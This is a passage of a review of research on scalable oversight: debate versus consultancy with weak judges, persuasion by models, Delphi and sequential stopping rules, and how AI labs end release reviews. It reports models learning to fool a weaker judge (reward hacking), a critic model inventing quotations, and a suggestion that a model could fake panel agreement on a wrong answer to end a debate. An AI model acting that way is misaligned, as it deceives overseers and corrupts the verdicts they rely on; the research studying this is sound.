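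In consultancy, the judge became more accurate over the six rounds. The judge asked the consultant a question each round and grew less willing to accept its answer, whether right or wrong. Accuracy can still rise in this case if acceptance of wrong answers falls faster than acceptance of right ones. For example, if right and wrong answers are equally common, a judge who at first accepts 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones is 55% accurate. If those rates fall to 90% and 70% after more questions, accuracy rises to 60%.

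*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate and consultancy more broadly, using 128 questions from each of nine sets, including mathematics, coding and logic. Cutting either format from three turns to one did not significantly change accuracy. With one turn, neither debater can respond to the other, so the replies apparently added little. Debate beat consultancy on every set. However, on questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was at most slightly better than letting the judge answer alone.

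*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained separate sets of models to win one-turn and two-turn debates. Judges were equally accurate with both, so a second turn didn't help them even when the debaters were trained.

Elasky and colleagues tested newer models and a more natural format. One model proposed a solution, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. Each then gave a rebuttal, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. With three of the five pairs of debater and judge, the score was 7 to 16 points higher under debate than under consultancy, and with the other two there was no difference.

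Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect on the judges' scores. In the three pairs that benefited, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. The whole gain therefore came from the critic's opening statement, which helped only if the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from one pair that didn't benefit, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of those from consultancy, but in only 16–31% of those with a critic. Further rounds can't help a judge that repeats the critic's claims without checking them.

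An extra reply helped in one training experiment when the judge was weakened. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems by rewarding it when a weaker model judged its solutions to be correct. Models trained this way can learn to fool the judge instead of solving the problem. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for longer. In preliminary tests, adding a rebuttal to the critic didn't help further. But when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words, the rebuttal made the judge's verdicts more reliable and the model's solutions more accurate.

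That weakened judge had believed a critic that invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. The rebuttal let the solver respond, but it also gave the solver the last word, so the benefit may come from the order of speakers as well as the extra turn. Khan and colleagues' weakest judge did worse with more rounds, so a longer debate doesn't always help a weak judge.

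Longer speeches carry a clearer risk than additional rounds. Without a word limit, the critic in the training experiment wrote longer and longer speeches and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer text. Khan and colleagues found the same bias in GPT-4-Turbo when they varied speeches from 100 to 300 words. Word limits corrected this in the training experiment but kept critics from fully explaining subtle errors.

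Nearly all these judges either chose between two answers or accepted or rejected a single one. The judge in *MADRAG* (2026) scored essays, which is a little closer to estimating a risk. One model argued for each essay and another criticised it. On both sets of essays tested, the judge's scores agreed much less with the reference scores after two rounds than after one. The researchers suggest that longer exchanges add wordiness and contradictions that make accurate scoring harder.

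### Judges who already hold a view

Judges usually know nothing about the science fiction stories they hear debated, whereas a risk reviewer often starts with an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. Each session had three rounds, and GPT-4o played the debaters or the consultant. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

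The average change in consultancy was small because large changes in opposite directions offset each other. When the consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, only 49.3% of judges still gave that answer at the end. When it argued against an incorrect answer, 74.7% changed to the correct one. A reviewer who questions a single adviser can therefore be easily swayed, but becomes more accurate only if the adviser is right.

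Debate also produced better probabilities than consultancy. The judges' Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the judges did only slightly better than that after debate and did worse after consultancy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) collected 507 human judgments on ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well. One question was whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or focused on exploratory research. About half the judges began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Each judge gave an answer, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each, and answered again. Other judges had a consultancy of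 the same length, or answered a related question after the debate.

Some judges then discussed the debate for 3 to 10 minutes in groups of two to four, led by a neutral coordinator. Others discussed it with two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, each arguing for one of the answers. The researchers also calculated what groups would have decided by voting without discussion.

| Human judges | Correct at first | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
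|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, as are the gains from both kinds of vote. It is less impressive than the total of 507 judgments suggests, because the percentages correspond to only 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. These judges also happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the improvement might have occurred if they had answered again without a debate. The final gap of about nine points between debate and consultancy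 is small for groups of this size.

Still, accuracy rose in every group that read a debate. People who had read a three-turn debate gained nothing further from discussing it with one another, and the small improvement after discussion with two models could easily be due to chance. Combining the judges' separate answers worked at least as well as extending the deliberation.

Judges' confidence ratings were somewhat useful for telling who was right. Among judges who had read a debate on the question they were answering, 61.3% were right, rising to 75.0% among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. If those ratings are probabilities, even the most confident judges were overconfident.

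Debate made some model judges more accurate and others less. When judges had no instructions about what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate, a drop that could be chance, and from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy. Three other commercial models showed no significant change. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and that these models already knew most of the facts.

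### Panels of model judges

Carro and colleagues also formed panels of three or seven model judges. They instructed each judge to hold a true or a false belief about the topic, and arranged each panel so that one side outnumbered the other by one. The judges read a debate, discussed it for three rounds and gave their final answers.

In panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority were much more likely to change their answers than judges in the majority. Correct minorities gave way more often than mistaken ones, except in panels that combined different models. This suggests that weaker arguments were not the only reason minorities gave way in the single-model panels.

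| Panel | Correct minority judges who switched | Mistaken minority judges who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the three-copy panels, correct minority judges gave way more often than mistaken ones, even though they had been more confident beforehand. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may have been more persuasive, or that the models followed the instruction to hold a false belief more firmly. If the second explanation is right, the result is partly a product of the instructions. The varied panels used different models and also gave the judges different personal backgrounds, so the experiment can't show which difference produced the benefit.

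Discussion raised the accuracy of the seven-member varied panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of copies, discussion had little effect unless the judges had to agree. Requiring three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, and from 92.6% to 81.9% in panels where most judges held the true belief. Voting avoided this loss. Enlarging the panels from three to seven members did not significantly improve accuracy with any method, so adding copies doesn't make up for a lack of variety.

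### Conversations with a single model

A reviewer might also question one model with no opposing model. Research on persuasion shows how the length of such a conversation affects what people believe, but it usually measures how much beliefs change, not whether they become more accurate.

Conversation can persuade people more than a single message does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults discussed political issues with models for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. GPT-4o shifted their opinions 2.9 percentage points (41%) more in conversation than with a fixed message, and GPT-4.5 shifted them 3.6 points (52%) more. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

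*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) found that a single message from a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as well as a dialogue. In two experiments, 2,193 participants described a theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and the message was tailored to those reasons. Roughly halving the length of the model's replies in the dialogue also left the effect largely intact, but the researchers chose the sample size for that test to detect a halving of the effect, so they might have missed a smaller loss. Telling the model to persuade without facts or arguments reduced the effect substantially.

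The two studies' results may differ because each single message in Costello and colleagues' study already answered the participant's own reasons. If conversation helps mainly by revealing a person's objections, it should add little once the model knows them. Neither study tested this explanation. The topics also differed, and evidence can refute many conspiracy theories but can't settle most political opinions.

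In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured when people change their minds during a conversation, which comparisons of a single message with a conversation don't show. Participants rated their agreement with a statement after each message from GPT-5, usually over four turns. GPT-5 argued against whichever side the participant initially favoured. About half the participants barely changed their ratings. The others shifted substantially in the early turns and then drifted part of the way back.

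The division into two groups comes partly from the method, because the researchers used an algorithm that sorts people into clusters whether or not a sharp boundary exists. But the early movement fits another experiment, *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), which measured people's acceptance of a persuasive message over five turns. Acceptance rose significantly in all four conditions, but in the control condition it did not differ significantly from one later turn to the next.

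A reviewer's estimate could move a long way after one or two replies from a model, and questioning the model for longer wouldn't necessarily undo the shift. The direction of the shift depends on which side the model takes. Recording the reviewer's estimate after every reply would show when it changed and which argument came just before the change.

### When the judge decides when to stop

A judge who decides when to end a debate can spend more time on hard questions, but may also feel convinced before hearing a reply that would change their mind. In the holiday example, a judge could choose Bali before hearing about the passport problem, or Alaska before hearing about the express passport service. Irving and colleagues therefore reject this rule and instead end the debate when one debater resigns because it doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind.

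Ending a debate when one side resigns works only if debaters can tell when they have lost. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, both sides tended to grow more confident of winning, so a losing model might never resign.

Michael and colleagues used a scoring rule meant to encourage judges to stop at the right time. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they continued the debate. A judge who is 95% sure, and whose confidence is accurate, can expect a score of 0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 = −0.29 from stopping, before any deductions for earlier rounds. A perfect score is zero, so the most this judge can expect to gain from continuing is 0.29, and another round is worthwhile only if the expected gain exceeds the 0.05 penalty. At 99.5% confidence, the most the judge can expect to gain is less than 0.05, so the judge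 should stop whatever the debaters might say next.

Overconfidence makes this calculation unreliable. When the judges of debates between people gave a final probability of at least 95%, they were right only 88% of the time. A judge who says 95% but is right 88% of the time scores −0.58 on average, so there is twice as much left to gain as the judge thinks. Stopping at 95% would be safe for a coherent judge, who would be right in 95% of such cases, but these judges were right less often, so the rule ended some debates too soon.

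Michael and colleagues examined every debate between people that the judge decided wrongly, to find out why. In 25% of these (about six of 24), the judge had stopped after the first round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8% (about two), the judge had switched sides and stopped immediately, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning. These figures don't show how much riskier early stopping was, because they leave out the debates in which judges stopped early and were right.

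The researchers propose requiring at least one more round after the first and after any change of side. They didn't test this, but Moore and colleagues' results give a reason to try it. If people's beliefs move sharply at first and then drift part of the way back, someone who stops as soon as they feel convinced may stop when their belief has shifted almost as far as it will. Requiring another reply would give their belief time to drift back before they decide.

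The extra round would probably not correct every early mistake. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater defending the right answer had not used important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument already in the transcript. Another round could give the debater another chance to find the evidence, but a judge who has overlooked an argument may need to reread the debate instead of extending it.

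## Tests of rules that stop on agreement, stability or confidence

A judge who feels convinced may end a debate too soon. To avoid relying on one person's sense of certainty, a panel can decide in advance to stop when its members agree, when their answers stop changing or when a measure of evidence passes a threshold. Researchers have tested such rules mainly for how many rounds they save and how often the final answer is right. They have rarely examined whether a rule raises or lowers risk estimates.

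### How Delphi studies end

Delphi panels have used stopping rules for decades, but many published reports omit the rule the panel followed. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviews 287 health studies that used the method to seek consensus.

| Reason for stopping | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Set number of rounds | 30% |
| Consensus | 23% |
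| Stable judgements | 9% |
| Other | 1% |
| Unclear or not reported | 46% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some studies fall into more than one category. Just over half the studies ran three rounds and about a third ran two.

Most of the studies defined consensus as a minimum percentage of experts giving the same or a similar answer. The median threshold was 75%, with a range of 40% to 100%, and 61% of the studies didn't report when the researchers had chosen their threshold. A team that sets the threshold after seeing the answers can pick one that the panel has already met.

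Schifano and Niederberger know of no analysis of how the stopping criterion or the number of rounds affects experts' judgements, but they describe ways the wish for consensus could produce such an effect. Experts may move toward the majority just to end the study. In an experiment they cite, participants were more likely to move toward the group's view when the feedback showed more than 75% agreement.

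Dissenters may also drop out. Among studies whose panels did not grow, the last round had on average 19% fewer experts than the first. If 14 of 20 experts agree (70%) and four of the six dissenters then leave, agreement rises to 14 of 16 (88%) even though nobody has changed their mind.

### Testing stability before agreement

In 1979 Dajani, Sincoff and Talley argued that a Delphi panel should continue until its answers are stable and only then check whether its members agree. Agreement is a poor reason to stop if it might disappear in the next round. The panel should then report a consensus, a majority or a lasting split. On this view, a lasting split is a result in itself, because further rounds are unlikely to resolve it.

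A small study illustrates the risk. In *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* (Holey, Feeley and colleagues, 2007), 12 health students rated eight statements about teamwork over three rounds. Agreement with one statement was 58% in the first round, 70% in the second and 59% in the third. An agreement rule with a threshold of 70% would have accepted the statement after the second round. But seven students agreed in every round. The percentage rose because two students missed the second round, and both disagreed with the statement in the third.

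Dajani and colleagues proposed a chi-squared test for stability, which compares how many people gave each answer in successive rounds. Holey and colleagues object that this doesn't measure whether responses are stable. If three reviewers switch from "safe" to "unsafe" and three others switch the opposite way, the totals stay the same although six people changed their minds. Holey and colleagues instead used weighted kappa, which compares each person's answer with their own previous one and allows for matches expected by chance. A value of 1 means identical answers, and 0 means no more similarity than expected by chance. For the students' rankings of the statements by importance, kappa between the last two rounds ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so some rankings were still changing when the study ended.

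Stability is also hard to establish with a small panel. In *Terminating Sequential Delphi Survey Data Collection*, Kalaian and Kasim (2012) give a made-up example in which 11 experts rate an item from 1 to 5. The mean rises from 2.73 to 3.55 between rounds, but a paired t-test, which checks whether the average change differs from zero, gives a p-value of 0.18. Kalaian and Kasim conclude that the responses have changed little and that the panel can drop the item.

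Ten of the 11 experts changed their ratings, six upward and four downward. With so few experts and such varied changes, the test could detect a shift in the mean only if it was about 1.3 points or more. Finding no significant change is therefore weak evidence that the mean stayed the same, and a panel that relies on this test could appear stable even when its ratings have shifted considerably.

Other measures that Kalaian and Kasim describe give conflicting results for the same data. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) changes only from 0.40 to 0.44, and they treat a difference close to zero as a sign of stability. But the correlation between the two sets of ratings is only 0.04, which by their criteria means the ratings are not yet stable. They recommend using several measures together and reserve the t-test for panels of at least 30, although the panel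 in their example is smaller.

Many Delphi studies drop an item as soon as the experts agree on it, which saves the experts' time. Schifano and Niederberger point out that nobody can then check whether the agreement was stable.

### Findings that take longer to settle

A panel takes longer to reach some conclusions than others, so a cap on rounds can change the balance of conclusions the panel reports. *Improving design choices in Delphi studies in medicine* (Veugelers, Gaakeer and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which 20 emergency physicians set minimum standards for Dutch emergency departments. The physicians spent four rounds defining the items and another four deciding which ones every department needs. The table shows how quickly at least 70% of them agreed on facilities and diagnostic services in the last four rounds.

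| Rounds completed | Settled, of items judged necessary | Settled, of items judged unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| One | 97% | 18% |
| Two | 100% | 45% |
| Three | 100% | 90% |

The panel eventually judged 40 of these items necessary and 22 unnecessary. If it had stopped after two rounds, it would have settled 40 items as necessary and about ten as unnecessary. The share judged necessary would have been about 80% instead of 65%, without any physician holding a different opinion.

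Veugelers and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to say no than yes. The physicians also often wanted to attach a condition before they called an item unnecessary. For 13 of the 22 items judged unnecessary, the panel agreed only once the wording guaranteed that patients could get the same service another way. Some of the necessary items may also have been easier to agree on, because the researchers deliberately included things that every department obviously needs, such as a toilet.

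The panel reversed its answer on one item. In the first round, 85% said that every emergency department needs access to a plastic surgeon. After the researchers added the option of guaranteeing a surgeon within the region, 95% said that individual departments don't need one. Under an ordinary agreement rule, the panel would have stopped after the first round with the opposite conclusion. It continued because the researchers revised an item and asked again whenever two members suggested a similar change, however many people already agreed.

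An AI review could have a similar imbalance. Suppose a panel assessing whether each of a system's safeguards is adequate quickly approves the clearly adequate ones but spends several rounds working out conditions before rejecting any. A two-round cap would then leave most favourable findings settled and most unfavourable ones marked "no consensus". If the person approving the release treats "no consensus" as "no objection", the cap makes the system look safer. Asking whether each safeguard is *inadequate* might reverse the imbalance, if the panel is slow because its members find it hard to answer "no". Veugelers and colleagues studied one panel and one wording of the question, so their results can't show which answers would be slow in an AI review.

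### Unanimous language models

Researchers can run every discussion between language models to a fixed length and then check which answers an agreement rule would have accepted. Wang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B discuss ten-option exam questions in eight subjects. The models first answered separately, then received summaries of one another's reasoning and probabilities in each of three rounds.

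The three models initially disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions. On 469 of these (23.9%), they eventually agreed on a wrong answer. The rate ranged from 12.1% in mathematics to 34.8% in law. Another 117 questions ended in wrong consensus even though the models had agreed from the start, for a total of 586.

Those 117 are only 5.3% of the 2,195 questions on which the models initially agreed. Unanimity was therefore a much better sign of a correct answer when the models reached it separately than when they reached it by discussion. Part of the difference arises because disputed questions tend to be harder. Even so, a rule that stops on agreement loses useful information because it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of unanimity.

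### Keeping every plausible answer

Wang and colleagues' alternative is the referral system introduced earlier. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. The procedure has four steps:

1. In each round, every model gives a probability for every possible answer.
2. The system takes the plain average of the models' probabilities.
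3. On a separate set of questions with known answers, it calculates one minus the average probability given to the correct answer. A high score means that the panel thought the truth unlikely. The system sorts these scores and uses them to set a cut-off.
4. For a new question, it keeps every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If one answer remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person receives the shortlist, and if none remain, a person reviews the whole case.

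Suppose there are 99 questions with known answers and the system may leave out the correct answer at most 5% of the time. The cut-off is then the 95th-lowest score. If that score is 0.90, the system keeps every answer with an average probability of at least 10%. It would act on a question with probabilities of 93%, 5% and 2%, but refer one with 85%, 12% and 3%.

If the new question is drawn from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set contains the correct answer. This guarantee holds even if the models' probabilities are poorly calibrated.

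The cut-offs also indicate that, on the questions the models found hardest, discussion made them even surer that the correct answer was wrong. In law, the system initially had to keep every answer with an average probability of at least 2% to meet the 5% target. After three rounds of discussion, it had to keep answers with a probability of only 0.3%. The cut-off fell in seven of the eight subjects.

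In the final round, the system kept more than one answer in 81.9% of the 586 cases of wrong consensus, so it would have referred about 480 of them to a reviewer. It would also have referred 31.9% of the 3,434 cases of correct consensus. About 4% of the unanimous cases it would not have referred were wrong, compared with nearly 15% of all unanimous cases. No person took part in the experiment, so it did not measure how many of the referred errors a reviewer would have corrected.

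The average covers large differences between subjects. In law, the system flagged 97.5% of wrong consensus but also 95.9% of correct consensus, so it did little except send nearly everything to a person. In mathematics, it flagged only 11.4% of wrong consensus. The models were right on about 95% of the mathematics questions, so the system could meet its target by keeping only their top answer almost every time.

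The mathematics result is a warning for reviews of rare harms. If one release in a thousand causes a certain harm, a system that always answered "no harm" would be right 99.9% of the time. It would satisfy a 95% guarantee while missing every harmful release.

Simpler rules caught almost as many errors as the conformal method. When Wang and colleagues referred every case in which the top answer's average probability was below 95%, they caught 79.4% of cases with a wrong consensus and referred only 26.8% of those with a correct one. Two other rules, with cut-offs tuned on questions with known answers, caught 79.7% and 80.0% of wrong consensus. Similar results are expected because all the rules use the same averaged probabilities, which sum to one, so a high probability for the top answer leaves little for any other answer. The conformal method adds the guarantee and a shortlist for the reviewer.

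### Why the guarantee depends on a fixed round

The guarantee applies to any round chosen in advance, but not if the system stops at the first round in which only one answer remains, because the stopping point then depends on the answers.

Suppose the system discusses 100 questions for four rounds, and in each round its set of possible answers omits the correct one for five of them. If it always reports the final round, it leaves out the correct answer five times. But the five questions could be different in every round. If each of these sets contains a single wrong answer and the system acts on the first single-answer set for each question, it could make up to 20 errors. Similarly, the chair who waits for a low reading from a noisy reviewer gives each new reading a chance to end the review in error.

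A cautious correction would allow a 1.25% error rate in each of the four rounds, so the total could not exceed 5%. The system would then have to keep more answers and refer more cases. Wang and colleagues mention such corrections but don't test them.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule of stopping at the first single answer, but claimed no guarantee for it. Across the eight subjects, accuracy on cases resolved before the final round was 90.0% to 96.8% under this rule, compared with 67.9% to 94.9% when stopping at the first unanimous answer. They call the improvement a selection effect, because the system raised its accuracy by declining to answer difficult questions. In law, it acted on only 6.2% of questions.

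Single answers that appeared later were also less reliable. On a larger set of logic questions, they were right 91% of the time when they appeared before any discussion and 81% of the time when they first appeared in the final round. Stopping early could still have been a mistake, because some of the wrong-consensus cases that the system flagged in the final round might have looked settled earlier, and it would have acted on them before it could flag them.

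### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald designed his sequential test in the 1940s to reach a decision from as few observations as possible. Morandi applies it to the alignment scores described earlier. The test compares the hypothesis that the debate has usefully converged with the hypothesis that it has not. Each score adds the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio to a running total, just as independent evidence adds to a reviewer's log-odds.

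The boundaries depend on two error rates that the user chooses: α, the acceptable chance of declaring convergence when there is none, and β, the acceptable chance of missing convergence when it exists. The debate ends with a finding of convergence when the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α), and with a finding of no convergence when it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). If both error rates are 5%, the boundaries are ln 19 ≈ 2.94 and −2.94.

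In Morandi's worked example, scores average 0.67 in converged debates and 0.37 in others. A score of 0.85 is about 111 times as likely in a converged debate as in one that has not converged, so it adds ln 111 ≈ 4.71 to the running total. This exceeds the threshold of 2.94, so the debate ends after one round. A score of 0.65 adds only about 1.50, so ending the debate would take two such rounds. A score of 0.20 subtracts 3.93, which ends the debate after one round with a finding of no convergence.

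Morandi chose the curves in this example for a simulation. For an experiment with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, he fitted new curves to debates on 40 arithmetic problems and 40 multiple-choice exam questions. This time, the hypotheses were that a debate would lead to a correct answer or to a wrong one.

On arithmetic, the average alignment score was 0.85 in debates that ended correctly and 0.38 in those that didn't. On multiple-choice questions, the average was 0.93 in debates that ended correctly and 0.95 in those that didn't, so agreement carried almost no information about correctness. With the curves fitted to those questions, a score of 0.85 subtracts about 0.2 instead of adding 4.71. At that rate, reaching the lower boundary would take 17 rounds.

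The table compares results on about 200 questions of each type for a single vote, five rounds of debate, and the sequential test with a cap of eight rounds.

| Method | Arithmetic: accuracy | Arithmetic: model calls | Multiple choice: accuracy | Multiple choice: model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote, no debate | 99.0% | 3 | 94.4% | 3 |
| Five rounds | 99.0% | 15 | 93.8% | 15 |
| Sequential test | 97.0% | 4.1 | 94.2% | 32 |

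On arithmetic, the test nearly always stopped after one round and used about a quarter as many calls as the five-round debate. On multiple-choice questions, it reached the cap 99.5% of the time and used twice as many calls as the debate. None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. The test therefore saved computation on arithmetic only by shortening a debate that had no measurable benefit, and a simple vote used even less computation.

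Morandi argues that the calibration is useful in itself, because users can learn from it that agreement is uninformative before they rely on it. However, his calibration sets were very small. At 99% accuracy, 40 arithmetic problems would produce less than one wrong answer on average, so the curve for unsuccessful debates is probably based on very few cases. The contrast between arithmetic and multiple choice is plausible, since models working separately can reach many different wrong numbers, but it needs to be tested with many more failures.

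Wald's error guarantees also assume that each score is independent of earlier ones, given whether the debate has converged. Models that have read one another's answers are likely to produce correlated scores. In Morandi's simulations, a correlation of 0.6 between successive rounds raised the error rates from under 2% to about 7%, above the 5% target. Morandi also warns that a model could end the debate quickly by deliberately making the panel appear to agree on a wrong answer. He did not test this, but it matters for a panel that includes a model with a stake in the outcome.

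### Stability detection

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (2025), Tianyu Hu and colleagues proposed a stability rule, which ends a debate among model judges once their behaviour stabilises and needs no answer key. Wang and colleagues object that such a rule can detect agreement but not whether the answer is correct. A panel that has settled on a wrong answer looks just as stable as one that has settled on the right one.

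In one of Morandi's simulations, a stability rule ended each debate when two successive alignment scores differed by no more than 0.05. The rule took 5.1 rounds on average and identified converged debates correctly 50.1% of the time, no better than chance. However, the simulation drew every score independently from an unchanging distribution, so two similar scores in a row could only be a coincidence. The result is therefore weak evidence about real debates, in which positions do settle.

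*SMADE-IE* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a stability rule with a threshold. It uses debate to resolve disagreements about how to label words in a text, such as whether "Amazon" is a company. The system keeps a running count of support and refutation for each of the two leading labels. It stops when the confidence implied by each count has barely changed since the previous round, or when one label is very likely to be better supported than the other. If neither happens before the cap, a separate scoring model picks the label.

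Confidence based on a running count becomes harder to change as the total grows, as in Choi and colleagues' model of debate. One more unit of refutation lowers 60% support to 54.5% if the count is six to four, but only to 59.4% if it is 60 to 40. A stability rule can therefore end a long debate even if new objections are still arriving. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of removing the whole debate, but not of the stopping rule on its own.

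### Learned moderators

A moderator can also learn from examples when to stop a debate. In *Meta-Moderator*, Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the stability rule) trained a small language model to supervise debates of up to five rounds. After each round, the moderator reads the question and the debaters' latest responses, then either continues the debate or stops it and gives a final answer.

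The researchers trained the moderator by reinforcement learning on debates about 1,000 questions with known answers. They rewarded it for following the required format, giving a correct final answer and choosing well between stopping and continuing. The right choice was to stop if at least one debater had the correct answer, and otherwise to continue. Learning this rule required an answer key, although the moderator had no access to one when it was used.

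The table gives accuracy with two Llama 3.1 8B debaters. GSM8K, AMC and MATH500 contain mathematics problems, StrategyQA tests multi-step reasoning, and MMLU contains exam questions.

| Method | GSM8K | AMC | MATH500 | StrategyQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 79.0% | 25.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% | 61.8% |
| Learned stopping, then a vote | 79.4% | 24.1% | 29.4% | 66.2% | 62.4% |
| Three rounds, then a learned final answer | 81.8% | 24.1% | 28.0% | 62.0% | 63.6% |
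| Learned stopping and final answer | 83.8% | 27.7% | 35.8% | 72.0% | 67.2% |

The full moderator beat the vote by about five points on average. Learned stopping followed by a vote gained only 0.3 points, so learning when to stop helped very little unless the moderator also chose the answer. A vote is a weak comparison with only two debaters, because any disagreement is a tie, but the full moderator also beat the vote on all five sets with three debaters.

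Hu and colleagues also found that, in debates on 500 MMLU questions, the correct answer appeared 385 times with an untrained moderator, which then failed to choose it 77 times. With a trained moderator, the correct answer appeared 351 times, and the moderator failed to choose it only 15 times. Training had also made debates shorter, which may be why the correct answer appeared less often. The trained moderator did better because it had learned to recognise good answers from questions whose answers could be checked.

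The moderator was trained only on GSM8K and MMLU, but it also improved on the other three sets, which contain kinds of question it had not trained on. Those sets still have definite answers, and some contain steps that a model can check. Nobody has shown that a moderator trained this way can detect when a panel has reached a good estimate of an unprecedented harm.

### Saving computation and reducing bias

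A rule that saves rounds does not necessarily reduce bias. Suppose harms occur in 10% of similar releases, and a panel's average estimate is 10% before discussion, 8% after one round and 7% after five. Stopping after one round instead of five saves four-fifths of the discussion, but the estimate is still two points too low, compared with three after five rounds. Such savings are likely when estimates change mostly in the early rounds, as they did when a single exchange between copies of a forecasting model removed about 90% of the variance between their estimates.

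A stability rule has the same limitation. It compares each round only with the one before, so the panel would count as settled if an estimate of 8% were followed by another close to 8%, regardless of the earlier fall from 10%. Comparing the latest estimate with the members' first private estimates would reveal that fall, but not whether it was justified.

Accuracy on exam questions doesn't measure bias in risk estimates. Two review systems could each judge 94% of releases correctly, with one making all its errors by approving dangerous releases and the other by blocking safe ones. Morandi, Wang and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues report how many errors their systems made, but their questions have no "safe" or "dangerous" answers, so the errors can't show a bias toward either.

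Researchers could measure this bias by running every discussion to the same length, recording all the estimates in each round, and calculating the average estimate that each stopping rule would have given. Any difference between two rules would come only from when they stopped, since the questions and arguments would be identical. Wang and colleagues already compare rules on a common set of debates in this way, but they score answers to exam questions. Using forecasts of events with known outcomes instead would show whether any rule gives risk estimates that are systematically too high or too low.

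## Choosing when an oversight review should end

An oversight panel has to turn its risk estimate into a decision, and approving a harmful system is usually far worse than withholding a safe one. Agreement and stability rules don't account for this difference. A better rule is to continue only while another round could improve the decision enough to justify the time and resources it takes. The real reviews described here instead end when time runs out, enough members agree, or someone with authority decides they have heard enough.

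### Who ends a review now

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads reports on what a new model can do and how well its safeguards work. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group can recommend release, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can make it without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse the decision. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026.

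Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who implements the company's safety policy, approve its risk reports and make the final decision on release plans. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' AI already poses. In a full external review, Anthropic sends the report to outside experts within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days, so the comments can arrive after the executives have decided. Anthropic intends to work toward finishing external reviews before the board and the trust consider the report.

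When a Google DeepMind model reaches one of the company's capability thresholds, the company releases it only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) doesn't identify that body. The body may be the Launch Review forum, which approves Google DeepMind's model releases (Google, 2026). A critical analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's governance section thin.

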